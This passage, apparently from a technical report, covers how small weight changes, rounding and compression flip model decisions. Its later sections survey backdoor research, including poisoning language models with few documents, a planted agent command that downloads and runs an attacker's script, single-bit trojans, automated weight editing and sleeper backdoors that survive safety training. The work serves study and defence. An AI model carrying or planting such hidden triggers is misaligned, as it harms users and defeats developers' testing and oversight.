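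The change stays hidden because ordinary inputs don't use the third feature. If their value for that feature were 5, their margin would fall from 1 to 0.8, and a tester who compared logits would notice the change even though the decision stayed the same. Real networks can easily contain features that ordinary inputs don't use. For example, a ReLU unit that subtracts 10 from the strength of some pattern outputs 0 when the strength is 10 or less, and 50 when it is 60.

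The change can be small because the third feature is so large in the rare input. If that feature were 1 instead of 50, the third weight would have to fall to −1 to close the margin, a change equal to 45% of the length of the original weight vector. The two inputs in the table have the same margin, but the smallest weight change that produces a tie is 0.71 for the ordinary input and 0.02 for the rare one. Keeping the output for the ordinary input unchanged increases the 0.02 by less than 0.1%.

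The decision switches abruptly because the network applies a threshold to an output that changes smoothly. When the third weight is −0.019, the rare input has a margin of 0.05 and the network allows the request. At −0.021, the margin is −0.05 and the network blocks it.

Evans and Tanner measured a similar effect in the last layer of an image classifier with a planted backdoor. Removing the weakest of the layer's ten directions lowered the margin from 19.24 to 14.90 on an ordinary image and from 8.21 to −8.53 on an image with the trigger. Each direction responds to one input pattern, so removing it affects the output most for images in which that pattern is strong.

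### When the first-order formula fails

The formula is exact for a ReLU network if only one layer changes and no unit switches on or off, but it can be badly wrong if a unit switches. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −0.1 on some input, so its output is zero, and its outgoing weight adds 30 times its output to the margin. The slope for every weight feeding the unit is zero, so the formula predicts that small changes to those weights won't move the margin. But a change that raises the unit's input by 0.2 makes its output 0.1 and raises the margin by 3.

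Depth makes the first-order formula less accurate even when no unit switches, because changes in successive layers multiply. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, illustrate this with a network that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = a × b × x. If both weights grow by 10%, the output grows by 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 21%, while the formula predicts 20%. With 16 weights, the output grows by 359%, while the formula predicts 160%. If each of the 16 weights grows by only 1%, the output grows by 17%, while the formula predicts 16%.

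Bernstein and colleagues prove that the relative change in a standard layered network's output is at most

Cᴸ × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1],

where L is now the number of layers and rₖ is the relative change in layer k. The constant C depends on the type of unit and on how unevenly the weight matrices stretch different inputs. If each matrix stretches some inputs ten times as much as others, C is at least 100, and Cᴸ for 16 layers is at least 10³². The theorem is therefore useless as a numerical limit for such a network, but it does show how small changes in many layers can compound.

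Their experiment supports the general pattern. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, then moved all the weights along the gradient. The error and the slopes grew roughly exponentially with the size of the change in the 16-layer network, but grew much less in the 2-layer network. But depth doesn't always amplify changes this much. In Evans and Tanner's ten-layer network, the Lipschitz limit was much closer to the actual size of change needed than the worst case for that depth would suggest.

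Another difficulty is that the gradient can change direction over many training steps, so a first step that looks harmless is weak evidence that the whole run will be harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers fine-tuning that starts out almost perpendicular to the weight directions on which an existing skill depends. Under its assumptions, after a short training time t, the Fisher-weighted movement into those directions is at least about ½ct² − εt, where ε measures how far the first step overlaps with them and c measures how strongly the path bends towards them. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, this lower bound is zero at t = 0.02 and 0.004 at t = 0.1.

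The formula's accuracy for real fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove that the formula stays accurate for longer if a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. They then used low-rank updates to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and compared it with a linearised version that follows the first-order formula exactly.

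In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the weights moved 2.52 without the penalty and 0.29 with the strongest one. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version fell only from 0.54 to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. On a grammar task, the divergence fell from 0.21 to 0.11 and accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. The divergence didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew. For comparison, the KL divergence between the original loan network and its large-change copy was 0.46. A first-order estimate can therefore describe the general course of fine-tuning but still be too inaccurate to predict individual decisions with small margins.

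## Rounding, compression and other changes not aimed at any behaviour

Some of a language model's margins are so small that a decision can flip even when the weights stay the same. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step of a calculation, so the logits depend slightly on the hardware and the number format. Compression usually changes the logits more, because it rounds or removes the weights themselves. Most of these changes affect the margins much like random noise, so researchers can estimate how many decisions will flip, but not how much those flips will matter.

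### Identical weights, different arithmetic

The BF16 format can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why one model can give different outputs on different machines. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the split can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together).

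Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of these settings, always taking the most likely token. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its output differed between settings on more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller rounding errors, that share fell to 2.2%. Storing the weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32 kept the share below 3.4%, so most of the divergence came from the arithmetic.

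At one point where the outputs of two BF16 runs with identical weights diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. A difference between two models' outputs is therefore weak evidence that their weights differ until a tester knows how often each model's output changes between runs on the same hardware.

### Two 16-bit formats

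Changing the number format can alter both the stored weights and the arithmetic. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, which stores numbers more precisely but covers a smaller range. They kept the model, prompt and hardware the same in each comparison and always took the most likely token. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different token sequences in the two formats. Repeated runs within one format were identical.

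For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they also separated the effect of storage from the effect of arithmetic:

| What differed between the two runs | Identical outputs on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Stored weights and arithmetic (BF16 and FP16) | 41% |
| Arithmetic only (BF16 weights, calculated in BF16 and FP32) | 42% |
| Stored weights only (BF16 and FP16 weights, both calculated in FP32) | 88% |
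| Nothing (FP32 throughout) | 100% |

Rounding the weights differently altered 12% of the outputs, while changing only the arithmetic altered 58%. Most of the differences between the BF16 and FP16 versions therefore come from the arithmetic rather than the weights.

The internal errors were about the same size whether or not the outputs diverged, but the margins between the top two logits were very different. At the first differing token, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the two logits were exactly tied in BF16. For prompts whose outputs agreed, the median margin at the comparison point was 5.9. Changing the format typically moved a TinyLlama logit by about 0.026, which is enough to reverse a near-tie but not to overcome a margin of 5.9.

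More precise arithmetic doesn't always make two runs match more often. When Du and colleagues recalculated only the last layer in FP32, and only where the margin was below 0.001, the share of identical outputs rose from 41% to 63%. Recalculating that layer at every step gave 60%, because the new values also disturbed steps where the runs had already agreed. Extending the recalculation to earlier parts of the network gave only 44% to 52%. The selective method stopped helping at a batch size of eight.

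### How one token changes the rest of a text

A language model adds each chosen token to the text and uses the longer text to choose the next one. Suppose two runs have both produced "I", and a rounding difference makes one continue with "know" and the other with "have". The runs now have different inputs, and their logits can differ by several nats instead of a few hundredths, because many words that fit after "I know" don't fit after "I have". Each further difference changes the input again, and the texts usually keep diverging even if no other rounding error changes a token.

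Even a tiny flip rate per token can alter most long outputs. If each token had an independent 0.35% chance of flipping, a 256-token text would have a 41% chance of containing no flips (0.9965²⁵⁶). With a 1% chance per token, only about 8% of texts would have none. Real flips cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide. In Du and colleagues' tests, the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens for most models. Of TinyLlama's 59 diverging outputs on GSM8K, 24 also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

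A model's wording can change without changing its answer. TinyLlama wrote identical text in both formats for 41% of the GSM8K problems but gave the same final number for 58%. The gap was much larger for Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Only 26.2% of its programs were identical, but 97.6% (all but four) had the same test result.

On GSM8K, however, the same Qwen model changed between right and wrong on 19 of 100 problems. It solved nine of them only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its accuracy was nearly the same, 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. For a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The share of texts that differ is therefore a poor guide to how many answers change between right and wrong.

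### Why flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

Felicio prevented this snowballing by giving each of the 802 altered copies the same preceding text as its original. The copies came from models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and covered nine kinds of change. Three were methods of rounding weights, and three were methods of pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The others were removing layers, adding random noise to the weights, and rounding the key–value cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens rather than weights.

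The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The square-root relation between flips and KL divergence follows from the margins.

Suppose a change shifts every margin by an amount s, upwards at half the token positions and downwards at the other half. A downward shift flips the decision only where the margin was smaller than s. Let ρ (rho) be the share of positions per nat of margin, measured close to zero. Then a share ρs of positions have a margin small enough to flip, and half of them shift in the right direction:

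flip rate ≈ ρs / 2.

For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit shifts, so it grows with s². Felicio writes the average margin shift as s = A√(2 KL), where A compares the movement of the margin with the overall spread of the logit shifts. Substituting this for s gives

flip rate ≈ (ρA / √2) × √KL.

If ρ is 0.1 and A is 2.5, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats gives a flip rate of about 1.8%. Quadrupling the divergence to 0.04 nats only doubles the flip rate, to 3.5%.

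The measurements support both assumptions, about direction and about size. At positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were downwards. For a given KL divergence, the compression methods moved the margins 91.5% to 100.5% as much as random noise did. At least in its effect on the margins, ordinary compression is close to a change in a random direction.

### Why the conversion varies between texts

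The factor that multiplies √KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across Felicio's combinations of model and text. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose two altered models each have an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, four tokens have a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average square root is 0.02. The first model is therefore expected to have about five times as many flips as the second, at the same reported KL divergence.

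GSM8K solutions resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly across tokens, so the same KL divergence corresponds to more flips.

Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to s at every token. When only two tokens have appreciable probability and the more likely one has probability p, a small shift s moves about p(1 − p)s of probability from one to the other. If positions are spread evenly over all margins, the average total variation is ρs/2, equal to the flip rate. In real text, positions become rarer as the margin grows, which lowers total variation, and other tokens also gain or lose probability, which raises it. These two effects nearly cancel.

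The difference matters when someone compares figures from separate reports. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with more flips also had the larger divergence. When the copies came from different models and texts, the order by KL divergence was wrong in 10.8% of pairs, and the order by total variation was wrong in 1.3%. For copies of the same model tested on the same text, the order by KL divergence was wrong in 0.2% of pairs.

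### Where the conversion fails

Felicio preregistered predictions for two further tests. In the first, eight of the models wrote computer code, which the main study hadn't included. Flips stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 times total variation for all eight, and still grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The other three predictions, all about KL divergence, did badly. The prediction that every kind of change would stay within 5.5% of a common curve failed for all eight models, and a formula for the conversion factor was off by more than the 15% allowed for five.

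The second test used three new models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 checkpoints compressed in formats used in practice. But on code, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for one model and to just below the registered minimum for another. When Felicio used one kind of text to predict flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL divergence.

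The square-root rule also fails for large changes. It worked well up to about 0.25 nats but increasingly underestimated flips above that. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of decisions flipped, so the flip rate could rise little or no further.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested total variation on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses among named options in a single step instead of writing text. For rounded weights on familiar kinds of question, the median ratio was 0.92, close to Felicio's. When the top eight of 28 layers were deleted, average total variation was 0.61 because the model had become far less confident, but only 2.4% of its decisions changed. On unfamiliar questions, the median ratio across all methods was 1.75. Total variation is a good estimate of flips when a change resembles random noise, but it can be badly wrong when a change shifts all the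 probabilities systematically.

### How many decisions compression changes

Mild compression leaves most decisions unchanged. In Felicio's tests, rounding weights to 8 bits produced a median KL divergence of 0.0009 nats. By the square-root rule, that corresponds to flips at roughly 0.4% to 1.7% of tokens, depending on the model and text. For 4-bit weights, the median was 0.108 nats, which corresponds to flips at about 4% to 19% of tokens.

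Dutta and colleagues likewise found almost no flips at 8 bits with GPTQ, a careful rounding method. Felicio notes that their flip rate is similar to label loyalty, a measure that a 2021 study of compressed BERT models had already used.

For Laya, the share of changed decisions depended heavily on whether the questions resembled its training data:

| Change to the model | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
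|---|---|---|
| BF16 instead of FP32 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Khan and Tiwari took the 800 unfamiliar questions from public benchmarks, where Laya does little better than guessing. A model that is close to guessing has small margins, so these figures partly reflect how poorly the questions suited it. Still, a test on familiar questions alone would have missed most of the changes. Laya also makes only one decision per question, so one flip can't lead to others. Rerunning it in FP32 with different batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions.

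The number of bits matters less than how the rounding is done. Suppose a matrix contains mostly weights near 0.02 and one weight of 0.83. If a 4-bit format covers the range from −0.83 to 0.83 with 15 evenly spaced values, the spacing is 0.119, and every weight smaller than 0.059 in magnitude becomes zero, which includes nearly all of them. Giving each group of 32 weights its own range limits the effect of a large weight to its own group. In Laya, 4-bit rounding changed 76% of decisions with one range per matrix, but 5.5% with one range per group of 32.

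Wrong answers change more often than right ones because their margins are smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's average probability margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which can keep accuracy steady even as individual answers change.

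Two compressed models with the same number of flips can still differ greatly in quality. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two pruning methods gave Gemma-3-4B nearly the same flip rate and a KL divergence of about 0.10 nats on GSM8K. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8 points. Flips measure how faithfully a compressed model reproduces the original's decisions, so they are suited to comparing the two models but not to judging the quality of the compressed one.

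### A few weights that the whole model depends on

Removing one well-chosen weight can do more damage than rounding billions of others. Earlier researchers had identified "super weights", individual weights that create unusually large activations in a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights to zero in five models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a science quiz where guessing scores about 25%.

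| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Removing two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights can leave it unable to predict text. Its largest weights have an absolute value of about 0.83, so removing any two moves the model a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2.

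Subramanian and colleagues then removed the two largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the effect isn't universal, but this test doesn't establish that. The published super weights had been found by looking for large activations, whereas they chose these weights only for their size, so Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B may have super weights elsewhere. The result does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

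Training only 4,096 weights selected as super weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, although the comparison was run only once.

Damage to a super weight is easy to detect because it affects almost every input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples tested.

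### Small changes at the start of training

A tiny change can also matter because later training magnifies it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They removed every other source of randomness, so any difference between the trained copies had to come from the initial change.

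Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions. The researchers tested this by moving in a straight line from one finished set of weights to the other and measuring how much the training loss, or error, rose along the way. A large rise, called a loss barrier, means the networks are in separate low-error regions. Reordering the hidden units to match didn't lower the barriers, which suggests the networks weren't just rearranged versions of each other. Their internal activations also differed.

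The sensitivity faded quickly during training. Changes of 0.01% of the weights' initial scale produced large barriers when made at the start, but much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

Fine-tuning is usually more stable because it starts from a trained network. But longer pre-training didn't always improve stability. On two of the language tasks, BERT models were least stable when fine-tuned from the last of three pre-training checkpoints. The language model OLMo also became less stable in some cases after more pre-training.

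These experiments show that a shared starting point and the same training data don't guarantee the same result. Because the copies had moved apart by the end, the experiments don't show that two finished networks with nearly equal weights behave differently. In the image classifiers, copies that ended further apart generally had higher barriers between them. In the fine-tuned language models, weight distance had little or no correlation with barrier height.

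## Changes that show only when a trigger is present

Ordinary compression raises and lowers margins almost at random, but a deliberately chosen weight change can target a few inputs without affecting the rest. The clearest case is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and hardly ever otherwise. A base model and its backdoored copy can give the same answers throughout an ordinary test but disagree on almost every input that contains the trigger.

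### Two rules in one network

A backdoored model follows one rule for ordinary inputs and another for triggered ones. If a user asks Khilar's model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" it answers Quito.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) formally defines when a backdoor works. If x is a prompt and τ(x) is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, the model must give the planted response to τ(x) but behave as usual on x. Researchers therefore report both the accuracy on ordinary inputs and the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted response, which this report calls trigger success.

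Training on ordinary inputs barely constrains the second rule, because training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error on the examples it uses. If no example contains the trigger, two sets of weights that differ only in their response to the trigger have the same error, so training doesn't favour either one. In the allow-or-block network above, the altered weight multiplied a feature that ordinary inputs don't use, so changing it didn't affect the error on those inputs.

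Even when some training examples contain the trigger, accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay almost constant. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a two-class classifier with a trigger unrelated to the features that separate the classes. A small share of poisoned examples, which teach the planted behaviour, shifts the margins of the two classes by opposite amounts, so one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses.

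Suppose the margins in each class are normally distributed with an average 2 standard deviations above zero, which gives an accuracy of 97.725%. If poisoning moves one class's average to 2.01 standard deviations and the other's to 1.99, their accuracies become 97.778% and 97.670%. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.0005 percentage points, far too little for a test to detect. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in such models, and proves a limit on how much it can harm the ordinary task.

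### Experiments that measured the weight change

Only some backdoor experiments measured how far the weights moved as well as accuracy, and matching accuracy isn't evidence that two sets of weights are close. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) started from trained classifiers and limited how far each weight could move. Within that limit, they trained copies to keep the original's predictions on ordinary inputs but give one fixed label to every input with the trigger, which was an extra word in a text or a small blank square in an image.

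| Classifier and task | Limit per weight | Relative change (Euclidean) | Ordinary accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text network, film reviews | 0.001 | 0.07% | 80.0% → 79.6% | 52.1% |
| Text network, film reviews | 0.01 | 0.54% | 80.0% → 75.8% | 92.5% |
| Text network, film reviews | 0.1 | 0.65% | 80.0% → 78.9% | 100% |
| Text network, subjective or objective | 0.01 | 0.47% | 88.0% → 88.5% | 100% |
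| 20-layer image network | 0.01 | 6.88% | 91.5% → 89.8% | 99.8% |
| 56-layer image network | 0.005 | 5.65% | 93.3% → 92.0% | 99.9% |

With the tightest limit, the film-review network gave triggered reviews the chosen label little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With the loosest limit in the table, it gave every triggered review that label, although its weights had moved by only 0.65% of their original length. The image networks needed relative changes roughly ten times as large. Garg and colleagues suspect this is because the backdoor had to redirect ten classes instead of two.

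A trigger can be an ordinary input rather than an artificial mark. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered the weights of face-recognition networks so that the networks were much more likely to accept a chosen impostor as an authorised user. The trigger was the impostor's unaltered face. Their search accepted only altered networks whose accuracy on everyone else had fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points.

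Later experiments changed far fewer weights. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues altered one hidden unit in each layer of an image classifier, along with the weights that carry its signal to the output. In all ten combinations of network and dataset they tried, the classifier gave every image with the trigger the label the attacker had chosen. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 0.02 to 2.7 percentage points.

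The altered units output zero on almost all ordinary images. Cao and colleagues prove that on those images the backdoored network gives the same outputs as the original network with those units deleted. The lost accuracy therefore comes from removing the few units' original function, and the planted rule causes no further loss.

Changing a single bit can be enough to make a network respond to a trigger. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) changed one bit of one 32-bit weight in the last layer of each of several image classifiers. The trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%. Earlier methods had to change roughly ten to a hundred bits.

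Changing one bit can, for example, turn a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. If an ordinary image gives that weight an input of 0.1, the weight's contribution to the logit rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely matters. If the trigger raises the input to 10, the contribution rises from 7.5 to 15, an increase 100 times as large.

A very narrow change can also give a language model a backdoor. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one language model edit the weights of others. The triggers worked 99.2% of the time on average, and the edited models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on general capabilities. In 17 of 18 runs, the editing model settled on changes to the final layer. Some were rank-one changes to a matrix, and others altered a single neuron.

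The number of changed weights is a poor sign of whether a backdoor exists. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), direct editing changed 83,407 weights of one target model, or 0.75% of the total, while fine-tuning on poisoned data changed about 11.18 million, nearly all of them. Fine-tuning on clean data can also change almost every weight.

### Experiments that compared only behaviour

Two large studies of poisoned training data provide evidence that a model can behave normally and still contain a backdoor. They do not show that a small weight change can create one, because both trained models from scratch and neither measured the distance between the weights of poisoned and clean models. That distance may be large, since changing even one weight at the start of training can lead to a different solution.

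In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained the models to work as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was either a file path containing the word "anthropic" or a rare string of characters.

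At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, and the unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. After the later stages, the poisoned agents wrote the exact reference command for 11.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on those tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts.

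The largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained the file path. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.06%, the highest rate without the trigger, which is per attempt. An average rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%, because 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. Even 8% is more than a hundred times the highest rate without the trigger.

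The second rule also applied to file paths the model had never seen. Just after the agents had learned to follow instructions, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts with unseen paths, compared with 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents. A tester who searches the training data for a suspicious phrase may therefore find only some of the inputs that activate a backdoor.

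Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each, to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

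For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The result makes sense if clean text, which never contains the trigger, does little to counteract the second rule. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured as soon as the poisoned training ended. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That was a single training run, but it suggests that getting a model to take a specific action after several more stages of training requires many more poisoned documents than getting it to produce gibberish.

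### Why later training leaves a backdoor in place

Sleeper behaviour is a backdoor that stays hidden through ordinary use and survives later training. Hu and colleagues tested survival by measuring trigger success after each of three clean stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second, DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

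| After this stage | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Before supervised fine-tuning, trigger success was low because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor became visible. Testing only the base model would have badly underestimated the risk. Larger models also retained the behaviour better. With the file path, final trigger success was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

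Clean training has so little effect because of how a training step is calculated. If a weight carries a hidden unit's output a to a later unit, its gradient is a × e, where e is the error signal at the later unit. If the hidden unit responds only to the trigger and no training example contains it, a is always zero, so the gradient is zero however large the error is. The weights that feed the hidden unit don't change either, because a ReLU unit has a slope of zero when it is off. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that fine-tuning leaves their altered units unchanged if no example activates them.

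Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still applies to these units, but its effect is usually small. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight shrinks by one part in ten million per step, or 0.1% over 10,000 steps.

A large language model rarely keeps its backdoor so separate from its other behavior. If the backdoor shares weights with ordinary text processing, training on clean text will change those weights and may weaken the backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken during clean training in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost 100% of the time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples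 into the earlier training, though three cases were too few to establish a pattern.

Backdoors that enter later can survive too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents" in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that they survived clean safety training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of the behaviour that needs correcting. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* studies removal when the developer does know the trigger, and so can produce triggered prompts at will and observe the planted response directly.

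### When clean examples create the backdoor

Clean data can leave a backdoor in place, and it can also make one appear. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned examples had no visible effect by themselves, and a backdoor appeared only after the researchers added clean examples.

Their main experiment used the language model Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. For the clean examples, the same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the model, on the lists and tested it on ordinary conversation.

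A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German on 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

More training doesn't explain the result. When Clarke and colleagues trained the student on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still never answered in German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned.

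When the researchers removed names from every example, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. It also fell to 0% when they replaced all the clean examples with general instructions and answers. The effect therefore required both the name and clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones.

The student in this experiment learned a trait from data that didn't visibly contain it, which is known to require a teacher and student with the same starting weights. The effect of clean data doesn't depend on that peculiarity, because it also appeared in three experiments without a teacher:

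| Planted behaviour | Poisoned data without the contrasting clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a 19th-century style, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, after training on examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 when a white patch is present | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The model gave the misaligned answers when it received the instruction that had accompanied the poisoned examples, which asked only that its solution pass a grading script. The untrained model's rate under that instruction was 4.3%, so this effect is much weaker than the others. The bird-name figures rely on a language model to judge style, and the researchers found that it judged leniently.

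Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so either could account for the trait. Let u be the part of the trait that the fitted model assigns to the task, and v the part it assigns to the name. Fitting the poisoned examples requires u + v to be close to 1, and fitting the clean ones, which contain the task without the name, requires u to be close to 0.

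Ridge regression also penalises large coefficients, which stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to stay near the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so producing the trait through the name requires a larger coefficient than producing it through the task. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model minimises

n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²,

where the penalty c on the name is much larger than the penalty a on the task. At the minimum, the slopes with respect to u and v are both zero, so

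n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + n_c)u = cv.

Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but no number task, so v alone predicts how strongly the trait appears. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values that Clarke and colleagues use as an illustration, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Assigned to the task (u) | Assigned to the name (v) |
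|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

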